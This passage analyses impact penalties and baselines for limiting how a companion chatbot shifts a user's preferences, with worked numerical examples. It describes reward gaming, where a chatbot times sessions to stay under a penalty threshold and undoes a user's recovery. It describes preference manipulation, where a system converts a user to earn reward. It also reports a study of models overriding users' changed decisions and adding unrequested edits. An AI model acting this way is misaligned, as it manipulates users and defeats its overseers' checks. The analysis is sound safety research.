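The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect, measured in standard deviations (d). With n people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n). An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is about 2.8 times the standard error, the multiple that Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

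n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Suppose the scale in the chatbot example is in standard deviations, so one evening shifts people by 0.01 and 100 evenings shift them by 0.63. The table lists these invented effects next to two measured ones.

| Effect | Size (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| One evening with the chatbot | 0.01 | 160,000 |
| Six months of changed feeds (Stray and colleagues) | 0.027 | 22,000 |
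| Seven weeks of X's algorithm (Gauthier and colleagues) | 0.12 | 1,100 |
| 100 evenings with the chatbot | 0.63 | 40 |

The accumulated shift is 63 times as large as the shift from one evening, whatever units we use, so detecting it takes about one four-thousandth as many people. A small company could afford to follow 80 people for 100 evenings, but few could run a one-evening comparison with 320,000 people.

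Researchers can reduce the larger number, 160,000, in two ways. First, they can use people's answers from before the experiment to subtract much of the ordinary variation between them. When earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, this cuts the number needed by 81%, to about 30,000. Stray and colleagues also used earlier answers, which helps explain how they could detect such a small effect with fewer than 10,000 people. Second, a developer could draw 1,600 new people for each group every day and combine 100 days of results, as long as one evening's effect on a newcomer stayed the same throughout.

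Either method would still give only an average, like the learning curves that Hohnhold and colleagues plotted. A developer could use such results to penalize a whole version during training or to decide against releasing it, but not to work out how much a single conversation had changed a particular person.

### Values, and people untouched by AI

These methods work best on behaviour that a company records automatically. Google can see that someone clicks on fewer ads, but it can't tell from the click rate whether she finds the ads dull, has learned where they appear on the page, or no longer wants the products. Researchers usually have to ask people what they value, and many people stop answering. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to the second and 3,739 to the third. They found no significant differences between the people who dropped out and those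 who stayed. In a chatbot trial the two groups might differ, because someone who has withdrawn from other people may also stop answering surveys.

Finding a control group without prior exposure is harder. In Google's design, everyone in the fresh group has already used version A, so the test can't detect a change that both versions produce, no matter how long it runs. Trials that compared one chatbot with another have the same limitation. Even Facebook's ad-free users have spent years using the rest of Facebook. A chatbot company could pay some of its users to stay away for six months, but they would start with habits from their earlier use and could switch to a competitor's chatbot.

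## Does predicting a future without the AI catch delayed effects?

An experiment can wait six months to see how people turn out, but a developer who penalizes tonight's conversation needs a figure much sooner. Krakovna and colleagues proposed getting it from inaction rollouts, predicted futures in which the system does nothing from a given point on. For the man in the new city, the calculation would be:

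1. Start from how he is after tonight's conversation, and predict the coming months with the chatbot silent from now on.
2. Start from how he would be if the chatbot had done nothing tonight, after the same earlier sessions. Predict the same months, again with the chatbot silent.
3. Compare the two predictions and subtract β times the difference from the reward.

In the discussion under the forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna describes this as comparing one action followed by k no-ops with k + 1 no-ops. The two predicted futures differ only in the system's current action. A robot that puts a vase on a conveyor belt is therefore penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase down, because the vase later breaks only in the future that includes that action.

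Suppose the chatbot talks a man out of joining a choir. He will be much the same the next day with or without the conversation, so comparing the two outcomes right after the session would show almost no difference. But if he had joined, by spring he would have a dozen more people to call, and a good rollout of the future without the conversation would include them.

Keeping the system idle in both futures matters, as Turner and colleagues show with a robot that will be switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Their basic penalty measures how much an action, compared with doing nothing for one step, changes the reward the robot could still collect for staying on. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ (gamma) of 0.996 per step, so staying on forever is worth 1 / (1 − γ) = 250. A robot that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second,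 which is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it straight away is therefore only 1, and a robot trained with this penalty still disabled the switch. If the robot is instead assumed to stay idle after the first step in both futures, it ends up on in one and off in the other, and the difference is about 250.

### One date or every date

The simplest way to compare two rollouts is to look at both at a single time step. Turner and colleagues used the ninth. Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses anything that happens later. It also misses an effect that has ended by then, such as a miserable week.

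Their alternative takes a weighted average over the whole predicted future:

RV = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^k · V(s_k), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s_k is the predicted state k steps into the rollout, and V is whatever the designers measure, such as the man's position on the 100-point scale between friends and the chatbot. The weights add up to 1 and shrink as k grows. The penalty depends on the difference between the two rollouts' weighted averages of V.

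The prediction covers every future date, but distant ones may hardly count. A lasting change of size D that begins n sessions from now adds γ^n · D to the difference, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a change that begins in 60 sessions keeps 55% of its size, and one that begins in 180 sessions keeps 16%. With γ at 0.9, the change that begins in 60 sessions keeps less than 0.2%. Brief effects also shrink. When γ is 0.99, a ten-point change that starts at once and lasts five evenings counts as only half a point.

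Averaging before comparing also lets opposite effects cancel. Suppose a pep talk moves the man 9 points towards his friends for 20 evenings, after which the attempt goes badly and he settles permanently 2 points nearer the chatbot. With γ at 0.99, the first 20 evenings carry 18% of the weight and the rest 82%. Each effect then contributes about 1.64 points, in opposite directions, so the penalty is almost zero.

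### Why full-length rollouts add up

These losses come from how designers read the rollouts. If both futures run to the same final date and the differences keep their signs, nothing is missing from the total. The short derivation below is not from the impact-penalty papers.

Choose a date T, with one session a day until then. Let F_k be the man's position on that date if the chatbot acts for the first k sessions and then stops. F_0 is his position if he never uses it, and F_T is his position if he uses it throughout. Then

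F_T − F_0 = (F_1 − F_0) + (F_2 − F_1) + … + (F_T − F_(T−1))

because every term in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The left side is his total drift. Now take any bracket on the right, F_k − F_(k−1). Both futures share the first k − 1 sessions. In session k, the chatbot acts in one and does nothing in the other, and after that it is idle in both until T. Each bracket is therefore a stepwise comparison with a rollout read at date T, and the signed charges add up to the total drift, however the sessions affect one another.

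The earlier argument with 101 copies of the man was similar, but it compared neighbouring copies immediately after the session that separated them. When 1% of his shift faded each day, those immediate charges added up to 1.0 after 100 evenings, although he had moved only 0.634. Comparing the rollouts on day 100 instead gives total charges of 0.634. When his shift grew by 2% a day even without the app, the immediate charges added up to 0.55 after 55 evenings, although his real shift was 0.99. Comparing the rollouts on day 55 gives 0.99.

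Statisticians use the same sum for courses of medical treatment. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (2015) calls the effect of one dose, with no treatment afterwards, a "blip". *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) restates a 2004 theorem by Robins that recovers the effect of a whole course by adding up blips, and *DeepBlip* (2025) estimates blips with a neural network. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is the performance difference lemma. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states it as the difference in performance between two policies being the expected sum of one-step advantages. One policy determines the situations in which each step is compared, and the other chooses every action after that step.

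*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves a discounted version by the same cancellation. Discounted penalties can therefore add up exactly too, if each session's penalty is also discounted by its date. But their sum is a discounted total, in which late drift counts for little.

Suppose each evening's conversation moves the man 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only after 30 days, perhaps because friends take that long to stop inviting him. The effect then lasts. By day 100 he has moved 0.70, and the conversations he has already had will move him another 0.30.

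| How the penalty reads the effect | Charge for one session | Total for 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the session | 0 | 0 |
| Rollout read nine sessions later | 0 | 0 |
| Rollout read on day 100 | 0.01 for the first 70 sessions, then 0 | 0.70 |
| The same, ignoring charges below 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted rollout, γ = 0.99 | 0.0074 | 0.74 |
| Discounted rollout, γ = 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

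Rollouts don't fix the earlier problem with thresholds. One of the discounted totals exceeds 0.70 because the totals include part of the 0.30 still to come. Choosing γ and the rollout length is a separate question.

### Predicting one person's future

A developer never sees most of these futures, because few people stop after exactly 37 sessions. The statistical methods work backwards from the outcome. They estimate the effect of the last session and subtract it, then repeat this for each earlier session until they have an estimate of the outcome with no sessions. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) applies this method to AI agents, estimating the effect of one intervention when no others follow. It uses one set of coefficients for each phase of a task, so each estimate draws on many steps. Chatbot studies would need some similar pooling, because one evening's effect on one person is far too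 small to measure.

The method depends on having the right formula for a session's effect and records of everything that influences both whether the man opens the app and how he later turns out. A bad day at work influences both, so if the developer doesn't know about the bad days, the method may attribute their effects to the chatbot. Randomly withholding some sessions would avoid that problem.

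Chance events also make the two predicted futures harder to compare. On AXRP, Krakovna discussed a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating some sushi. She wanted the comparison to hold that event fixed, so that the robot leaves the sushi alone whether or not the person comes. Suppose the man's brother has a 10% chance of calling tomorrow. If a simulator draws that chance separately for each rollout, the call will happen in only one of the two futures 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and a chatbot with no influence will sometimes incur a penalty. Using the same random numbers for both rollouts fixes this in a simulator, but Krakovna did not know how to do the equivalent outside a simulation.

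Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of particular futures. This removes the influence of luck but can hide a real effect. A chatbot might discourage the man from answering his brother's calls but prompt him to make as many calls himself on other days as he misses, leaving the probability that they talk unchanged.

Lindner and colleagues also warn that in some settings, tiny actions lead to very different futures. Almost any action then looks like a large impact, so the system either does nothing or has a β too low to restrain it. People's lives are at least partly like this. If a conversation with an AI ends five minutes later, the person may miss a bus and end up in a different seat at a party, and a long enough rollout would count whatever followed as part of the AI's impact.

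### When one session takes the whole charge

The correct total can still be attached to an unhelpful session. Suppose each conversation adds 1 to the strength of the man's habit of confiding in the chatbot, and 5% of the habit fades each day:

h(t+1) = 0.95 · h(t) + 1

Once his habit h passes 10, he gives up his weekly call with his brother for good. Starting from 0, h reaches 9.73 after 13 evenings and 10.25 after 14.

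After the first session, one rollout starts with a habit of 1 and the other with a habit of 0. The chatbot is silent in both, so the habit fades, the weekly call continues, and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero for each of the next 12 sessions, because none of them would raise his habit above 10 if the chatbot then stopped. In session 14, the conversation raises his habit to 10.25, while silence would leave it at 9.25, so the whole penalty is assigned to that session.

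The total is right, and ignoring small charges would do no harm here because the charge arrives all at once. But a developer watching the penalty would have seen nothing for 13 evenings, and a system trained to look only one session ahead would have had no reason to behave differently until the fourteenth. If β were high enough, the system would then stay silent that evening, talk the next, and continue with a conversation roughly every other night, keeping the man just below 10. This might be a good outcome if the prediction were exact. But if his real threshold were 9.5, he would already have given up the calls on evening 13, when the predicted charge was still zero.

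The penalty can fall on a more arbitrary session if the change is reversible. Suppose he resumes the calls whenever the habit falls below 10, and we check the rollouts on day 100. After 86 sessions, the habit is near its maximum of 20 and takes about two weeks without sessions to fade below 10. He has therefore resumed the calls by day 100 if he stops after 86 sessions, but not if he stops after 87. The whole penalty falls on session 87, though nothing unusual happens in it.

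An obvious objection is that the rollouts are unrealistic, since the chatbot will be there again tomorrow. Lindner and colleagues propose that the system continue its current policy in the future that follows its action and stay idle in the baseline future. In the original habit example, where the change is permanent, this gives an early warning, because after session 1 the future with nightly conversations reaches 10 and the baseline doesn't. But the two futures differ in the same way after each of the first 14 sessions, so the penalty counts one change 14 times. A designer could lower β to compensate, but the right correction would depend on how quickly each person forms habits.

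The comparison works less well if both predicted futures include continued chatbot use. If the man skipped the chatbot on only one of those evenings, whichever it was, he would still pass 10 by evening 16 at the latest. Skipping one session therefore makes no difference on any later date, and every penalty is zero even though he has stopped ringing his brother. *Knowing When to Intervene* fits a separate model for each assumption about what comes next. In this example, the total penalty is one full change, 14 full changes or zero, depending on the assumption.

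### Doors left open

Krakovna's main objection to the stepwise baseline applies even when rollouts predict the harm correctly. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a robot sent to a shop must open the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase.

Suppose the broken vase counts for 5 points. When the robot opens the door, the rollout predicts the breakage and the robot loses 5 points. Once the robot is outside, the new baseline is that it does nothing, the door stays open and the vase breaks. Walking on to the shop matches this baseline and adds no penalty. Closing the door saves the vase, which departs from the baseline. If the penalty counts any difference, the robot loses another 5 points. If it counts only losses, closing the door adds no penalty, but it doesn't restore the first 5 points and it takes a little time. Either way, the robot's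 best choice is to leave the door open.

The same thing happens to Krakovna's car near the red light. It is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and braking does not cancel the penalty. Krakovna said on AXRP that she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good choice, and her later paper recommends the initial inaction baseline, in which the door was never opened.

The summation identity helps trace the fault to dropping the penalties' signs. With signed penalties, closing the door would count as −5 and cancel the earlier 5, which matches the fact that nothing broke. Taking absolute values or counting only losses prevents this cancellation. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* counts only losses deliberately, because its penalty is meant to apply only to harmful effects.

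Refunds can bring back offsetting, as with the rescued vase, because signed charges add up to a comparison with never having acted. Designers also have to decide which direction earns the refund, because the baseline can't determine this. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that side-effects research uses the baseline as a reference for measuring impact, not as a standard of how well things should go. A chatbot that gets a refund each time a man moves towards seeing friends might keep pushing him to do so, even if he liked his evenings alone long before he installed it.

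Suppose that in October the chatbot encourages the man to skip Thursday football and stay in to talk. The rollout predicts that the team will soon replace him, even if the chatbot goes silent, and that this will move him 6 points away from his friends. The developer subtracts 6β that night. The following week he still has time to ask for his place back, but by default he won't. A reply that persuades him to ring the captain therefore moves him 6 points from the baseline. Although this returns him to where he started, the chatbot either incurs a second penalty of 6β or gets no credit. If training also rewards return visits, the chatbot earns more by talking about films, because he is free to come back on Thursdays if he isn't playing football.

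Krakovna and colleagues want systems to undo effects that were only a means to the task, like the open door, but to keep effects that were the point of it. Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph, protecting whatever follows from reaching the goal, and letting the system undo the rest. Their method requires a goal the system can reach, and they leave open how to handle tasks that earn rewards along the way instead. A companion chatbot's task fits that description fairly well.

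### Steering on a winding road

On the winding road, the stepwise baseline gave no penalty for spilled coffee because the car would have crashed anyway. In the same forum discussion, Krakovna says that adding rollouts creates a different problem, because the car can then be penalized repeatedly for staying on the road.

Suppose a parked car sets off, takes ten bends and parks again. At each step, we predict what happens if the car acts and then does nothing, and what happens if it does nothing from that step on. We compare the two predictions at a date after the journey ends, counting a wreck as 10 points. Setting off and then doing nothing leads to a wreck, so setting off adds a penalty of 10. Steering round the third bend and then doing nothing leads to a wreck at the fourth, while doing nothing at the third leads to a wreck there. The car is wrecked by the comparison date either way, so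 steering adds no penalty. Parking safely avoids the predicted wreck, so a penalty on any difference adds another 10. The total is 20, even though nothing went wrong on the journey. If we compare the predictions at every date instead of only the last, each bend also adds a penalty for the extra time the car stays intact. Signed penalties, measured at the end, would again give the correct total of zero.

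Krakovna calls this a general problem with inaction rollouts and says it needs fixing. A car wouldn't incur these repeated penalties if it were compared with one that never left its parking space.

A chatbot is likely to have trouble with plans that take more than one evening. Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot in a rollout can jump but can't prepare its landing, because it does nothing after the first action. Suppose the chatbot asks the man on Monday about his father's death, intending to help him write to his brother on Tuesday. In the rollout, Tuesday's conversation never happens, so he spends the week upset and the chatbot is penalized for Monday's session. A system trained this way would learn to keep each conversation complete in itself, which is safer in some cases but would rule out much of what a therapist does.

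The gentler no-ops discussed earlier, such as following the road or giving a short, kind reply, would help here, but the rollout would no longer predict a future without the AI. Letting the full current policy continue avoids the need to design such a default, but it causes the double counting or missing charges in the habit example.

### Paying to limit later choices

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the stepwise baseline can make a system inconsistent over time, meaning that the system would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later.

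In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty measures changes in how quickly it could reach a red button, which it will not press. The direct route to the blue button is eight squares long, but following it changes the robot's distance from the red button, so the robot incurs a penalty step after step. If the robot can bar itself from moving south for a long time, it can no longer reach the red button soon from anywhere on its route. It incurs one penalty for this loss of ability, then takes the direct route without further penalty. The robot was never going to move south, so the restriction reduces its total penalty without changing what it does.

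In a follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong concludes that the inconsistency comes from the distance measure, not from the baseline resetting at every step. The robot's ability to reach the red button depends on the best actions it could take in future, so removing an action changes the penalty. A penalty that depends only on the previous and current states of the world works like an ordinary reward and gives the robot no such reason to restrict itself. He adds that this is partly a matter of description, because a robot barred from going south could also be described as being in a different state. The robot might still put itself into that state in practice.

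A commenter on the post doubts that real systems have a way to restrict themselves without losing anything that their designers also forgot to model. The commenter also suggests ignoring the restriction and calculating the penalty as if the robot could still go south. If the calculation does account for restrictions, though, the system might be able to lower its penalty with little more than a believable promise.

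Armstrong's objection is less serious for a penalty based on what the man actually comes to want. An idle rollout already assumes that the chatbot takes no further action, so removing some of its options changes neither predicted future. The objection would matter more for a penalty based on how far the chatbot could sway him if it tried. The chatbot could reduce that penalty by ruling out arguments it was never going to use, while continuing the friendly evening conversations that were changing him.

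## Should the person be compared with someone who never used the system?

After half a year of evening conversations, the preferences of the man in the new city are very different from what they would be without the chatbot, and a stepwise baseline leaves out most of that difference. The initial inaction baseline includes it by comparing him with a version of himself who moved but never opened the app. In the additive example, where each conversation adds 0.01 to his shift and 1% of the shift fades daily, the difference from this baseline is 0.01 after the first evening and 0.63 after the hundredth.

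Some design choices that made the stepwise penalty ineffective are much less harmful under the initial inaction baseline. If the penalty ignores every shift below 0.02, the stepwise version stays at zero, but under the initial inaction baseline the man passes that limit on the third evening. Squaring the distance made the stepwise penalty favour slow influence. With the initial inaction baseline, it makes the penalty 144 times as large for a total shift of 0.6 as for a total shift of 0.05, however slowly either built up.

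The initial inaction baseline also gives the chatbot a reason to reverse his shift, much as Krakovna's robot has a reason to close the front door behind it. Suppose that on the hundredth evening the chatbot persuades him to ring his brother, which lowers his shift by 0.02. A stepwise penalty on any difference would count this against the chatbot. Under the initial inaction baseline, the call lowers that night's penalty by 0.02β and later penalties by an amount that shrinks 1% a day, for a total reduction of about 2β.

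*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* tested this baseline in small grid worlds. The robot earned extra reward for staying able to complete tasks that someone might set it later. In the sushi restaurant, this reward alone made it take the customer's dish in every episode, because some future tasks would be impossible once the customer had eaten it. When the researchers counted only tasks that would still be possible if the robot had never acted, it left the dish alone. In a version that used a neural network to estimate the extra reward, this change reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode. The robot learned what happens when it does nothing from tens of thousands of practice episodes, but the man moves to a new city only once, so a system couldn't learn his baseline by the same kind of repetition.

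### Changes the person asked for

Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to cut down on drinking. Three months later, her desire for a drink in the evening is 2 out of 10, and without the chatbot it would still be 7. With β at 1, the chatbot loses 5 points of reward every day she stays well. If it coaxed her halfway back to her old habits, it would lose only half as much. This is the same offsetting that made robots return the vase to the conveyor belt. A stepwise baseline would have penalized the chatbot for her improvement only as it happened.

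Krakovna's first repair changes the task reward rather than the penalty. The robot could earn points at every step while the vase is safe, instead of earning them all for lifting it off the belt. If it earns more than the penalty of 2 points a step, it no longer gains by putting the vase back. The argument for this repair is that designers can reasonably be expected to say what a system's job is, even though they can't list everything it should avoid. A chatbot that earns 6 points for each day the woman's craving stays low, against a penalty of 5, scores higher by keeping her well.

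This works where somebody has defined the task and can check that it is still done. A companion chatbot's task is much vaguer, and rewarding it for each day the user is content brings back the original problem. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so changes him so that his reaction earns it 100 points every time after that. A system rewarded for Bob's satisfaction at each moment does best by converting him, as long as it plans at least three steps ahead.

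A recurring reward can also remain in place after the wish behind it has gone. For example, a tutoring chatbot that earns points for every week a pupil still loves algebra stops earning them when her interest shifts to history.

Counting only lost abilities is another way to protect what people have learned. For a goal that takes a known number of steps, the penalty in the grid worlds is equivalent to

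max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n)

where n′ is the number of steps needed to reach the goal from the baseline, n is the number needed from the actual state, and γ is the discount factor. The original formula concerns what the robot could do, but a designer could apply it to the user. If the goal is to have a friend to ring on a bad night, the man's imaginary double might manage it in a day, while the man himself, having let his friendships lapse, would need 30. With γ at 0.99, the loss is 0.99 − 0.74 = 0.25. A pupil who can solve in a day what her double would need months of study to solve has lost nothing, so the tutor gains nothing by making her forget.

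This measure counts lost abilities but not changed preferences. If a man could still call his brother tonight but no longer cares to, the measure shows no loss, even though the penalty was supposed to detect that change.

### Holding people to who they were

In principle, the initial inaction baseline allows for natural preference shifts, the changes that would have happened anyway. But a designer has to estimate those shifts, and the best information about the man without the chatbot comes from his first evening. The less the designer knows about how he would have changed since then, the more the estimate relies on what he was like that evening. The designer can therefore end up using the starting-state baseline without meaning to.

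Relying on a person's first preferences risks what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". In one of their examples, developers train a therapy chatbot on what a man called Charlie approves of at the start. If he approves of unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Relying on early preferences can also lead to a change the person ends up hating. Derek, whose story they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but he is miserable as one after an assistant helps him achieve this.

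*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* works out what a constant pull towards the past does to a person whose circumstances keep changing. In its model, an assistant keeps a record of the user's values and pulls him towards that record with strength α. The record catches up with the user at rate λ. Experience meanwhile pulls him at rate w towards the values that suit his circumstances. If those circumstances change at a steady speed, the user trails behind them by

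lag = speed × (α + λ) / (λ · w)

With no pull from the assistant, the lag is the speed divided by w. It is twice that at the paper's default settings (α and λ both 0.1), and six times that with α at 0.5. A penalty that gives a chatbot an incentive to move people back towards a baseline would act as this kind of pull.

The user might not notice how much the assistant is holding him back, because it seems to understand him equally well regardless. In the same model, the gap between his values and the assistant's record of them is the speed divided by λ, whatever the value of α. When the researchers simulated a sudden change in circumstances, users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α at 0.5 stayed stuck and kept using the assistant. The suggested remedy is to weaken the pull and update the record faster whenever the user falls behind his circumstances. That requires a measure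 of which values suit him, which no developer has. The model also assumes that keeping up with one's circumstances is an advantage.

Chatbots can hold people to their earlier decisions even without a penalty that encourages it. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested how six models respond when a user changes their mind. In each run, a model and a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the executive's decision to remove an employee, Alex. The executive then asked for a letter that went against that discussion, such as an offer to take Alex back. The models wrote a usable letter in 197 of 270 runs. When five of the six received the requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote the letter every time.

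The number of letters written in 45 runs ranged from 4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 45 for GPT-5.5. Of the letters the models wrote, 36% contained changes the executive hadn't asked for, such as added apologies.

People can miss changes of this sort. Yang also ran an experiment in which 360 participants argued for an investment, then decided to withdraw and asked an AI assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant, which followed a script, wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Three-quarters of these people sent it, including 11 who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

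Yang contrasts this with sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what a user says now. A penalty based on a comparison with someone who never used the system reduces the reward for one of these mistakes but risks encouraging the other.

### A man nobody can meet

Without the system, the person might have joined a choir, fallen in love or moved home within a few months. As time passes, more could have happened to them, so estimates of what they would want get worse.

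The shift also grows, at first faster than the error. Suppose that each day after the two lives diverge adds a random error of 0.02 to the estimate. Random errors partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of time. In the additive example, the shift is half the size of the typical error after one day, 2.4 times the error after 30 days and 3.2 times after about 125. The shift then levels off while the error keeps growing, and after 1,000 days the shift is only 1.6 times the error. With these invented numbers, the comparison is most informative after about four months.

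A randomly chosen group of non-users removes much of this guesswork, at least for averages, and Facebook's ad-free group shows that a company can maintain one for years. But chatbots can also affect people who never use them. If the man's friends have all started confiding in chatbots, his double also has fewer people to ring, and the measured shift is smaller because both have changed.

Carroll and colleagues compare a system with the status quo in which it doesn't exist. For a popular chatbot, that world is very different from one in which just one person doesn't use it. No company could observe a world without the chatbot by withholding the app from a few thousand people.

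### Counting only the last W sessions

A designer can also compare the man with how he would be if the chatbot had done nothing for only the last W sessions. This is the stepwise baseline when W is 1 and the initial inaction baseline when W covers his whole history. The table uses the additive example for a man who has a session every day and has already used the app for at least W sessions.

| Window (W) | Measured shift | Largest total shift if the measured shift must stay below 0.02 |
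|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | The whole scale |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The last column depends on how much of an old shift remains after the window. If a share c carries over each day, c^W remains after W days. A chatbot that keeps the measured shift below a limit L therefore keeps the total below L / (1 − c^W). With longer windows the limit is harder to meet, and the chatbot in the example would have to influence him much less. If the effects never fade, no window limits the total. A limit of 0.02 per 30 sessions then allows another 0.02 every month for as long as he keeps the app.

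Naiff and Goel discuss a similar compromise, in which the system plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the result with doing nothing over those steps. This brings back offsetting within those steps and misses effects that appear later. They think the compromise may be worthwhile. We often want to undo a recent effect, as with the open door, while reversing an old one can hurt people who have come to depend on it. If a chatbot talked a man into leaving his job last week, we might want it to help him reconsider. A year later, when he has retrained and someone else has his old job, reversing the decision could hurt them both.

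For a lasting change of size D, the stepwise baseline applies a penalty of βD once, a window of W sessions applies it W times, and the initial inaction baseline applies it at every session for as long as the change lasts. With W at 30, the woman's chatbot still has a bad incentive to undo each part of her recovery for 30 sessions, after which that improvement becomes part of her baseline and is no longer penalized.

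After 180 evenings, the man's preferences have shifted by 0.84 in total. A 30-session window attributes 0.26 of that shift to the chatbot and leaves the other 0.58 in the baseline, where this slow drift is likewise treated as his own.

The earlier error calculation also applies to windows, because the two histories being compared diverged W sessions ago. A window of about 125 sessions would be best in this example. Other outcomes would need windows of different lengths. Pandora's listeners, for example, took more than a year to finish reacting to extra ads.

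### Starting the comparison again

Krakovna's second repair restarts the baseline whenever the system earns its task reward. Once the robot has earned its reward for lifting the vase, the baseline becomes a robot that does nothing from then on. The vase is safe in that baseline, so putting it back on the belt would add a penalty instead of removing one.

The method assumes that rewards are rare. If a chatbot is rewarded for ratings or return visits, its baseline would restart almost every session and be very close to the stepwise baseline again.

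In education, the baseline could restart at rarer events, such as exams. When a pupil passes one, the tutor's new baseline could be a pupil who passed the same exam and then stopped using the tutor, so the tutor would have no reason to undo the algebra she learned. But the new baseline would also include any other changes in her by then, such as being unable to begin a problem without asking the tutor. Krakovna would therefore keep an inaction rollout at each restart, so that the penalty covers lasting side effects before the baseline changes. Someone still has to decide which changes in the pupil were intended and which were side effects.

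The man's evenings with the chatbot don't lead up to anything like an exam. The nearest equivalent might be a review every six months, in which someone looks at how he has changed and decides which changes to accept.

### A budget for influence

Instead of subtracting a penalty, *Constructive Alignment* sets two limits on how far a person's expected preferences under the AI system's policy π may diverge from those under a reference policy π₀. With θ_t standing for the person's preferences at time t, the divergence is

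Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

The divergence must stay below a cap, δ_max, at every step, and the sum of all the divergences must stay below a budget, B.

The cap limits the total divergence at each date, because Δ(t) is the whole distance between the two courses at time t. The paper, however, presents it as a limit on the speed of change and calls δ_max the largest permitted single-step shift. With δ_max at 0.1, the man's chatbot breaks the cap in the eleventh session, when his shift reaches 0.105, although he is moving no faster than before. From then on, it could hold him near 0.1 only by talking to him about one evening in ten. Yet the cap would allow a single conversation that took him from 0 to just under 0.1.

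A true speed limit has to compare one date with the next. If preferences are lists of numbers, we can write the gap between the two courses as g(t) = E_π[θ_t] − E_π₀[θ_t] and require

‖g(t) − g(t−1)‖ ≤ v_max

The double bars stand for the size of the change. Subtracting the gaps rather than the distances keeps track of direction. Someone who goes from 0.1 on one side of the reference to 0.1 on the other has moved by 0.2, though his distance from it has not changed.

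The man's gap grows by 0.01 on the first evening and by 0.0037 on the hundredth, so a speed limit of 0.02 per evening would never restrain the chatbot, and his gap would still end at 0.63. The cap in the formula therefore protects better against slow drift. A designer could also add a speed limit to protect against sudden influence.

The budget adds up distances over time, so the amount used depends on how long a shift lasts as well as how large it is. In the additive example, the divergences sum to about 37 over 100 sessions, the same as a constant shift of 0.37 from the first session onwards. After 180 sessions, the sum is 97. Even a stable change that the user is happy with eventually uses up the whole budget.

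Much of the effect also arrives late. Each conversation adds 0.01, which then fades by 1% a day, so it eventually uses 1 unit of the budget. After 100 conversations, only 37 of the 100 units have accumulated. If the conversations then stopped permanently, the other 63 would still accumulate over the following months and years. A system that stops when its running total reaches B will therefore still exceed B. To stay within 37 units indefinitely, it could hold only 37 such conversations.

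Both limits also use averages. If a chatbot is equally likely to move someone 0.5 towards his friends or 0.5 away from them, his expected preferences don't change. The divergence is therefore zero, even though he is certain to change a lot.

### Who may start again

A company that earns money from return visits has an incentive to choose frequent restarts and a large budget. In the additive example, if it restarted the comparison with each monthly update, the measured shift would never go much above 0.26, however far the man's preferences had moved in total. Even if every company kept to its own limit, five apps that were each allowed to shift his preferences by 0.1 could together shift them by 0.5.

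The user seems a better person to ask. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn the design himself. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and he was delighted. Carroll and colleagues give a harder case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

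Yang treats the programmer's case as legitimate because he had authorised the rule. Alice authorised hers too. If she can never cancel it, she stays bound by a choice she may no longer agree with, but if she can cancel it the moment she is hungry, it does nothing. A waiting period of a few days would at least separate a change of mind from a craving, but it wouldn't help with a change that had built up over months.

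That sort of change can alter the judgment we would rely on. *Constructive Alignment* separately requires reflective endorsement, which means that the person supports the whole course of events when judging by their final preferences. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging by the final self leaves a system free to shape that self. In one version of Alice's story, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well, and in the end she is truly satisfied. Asking again at regular intervals may not help, because someone who is already locked in may ask to stay that way.

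Shi and colleagues found in the month-long ChatGPT trial that people's answers can move within weeks. A developer who asked for permission on the trial's last day would have been asking people who had already moved a little towards the chatbot.

Ratings of Claude conversations suggest that users' judgment is least reliable when they have come away with distorted beliefs about reality. Among conversations with signs that harm had actually happened, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings when their beliefs had been distorted, but well below-average ratings when the harm was to their value judgments or actions. Users who have accepted a false story have no reason to complain, unlike those who regret sending a message. These ratings come only from users who chose to give them.

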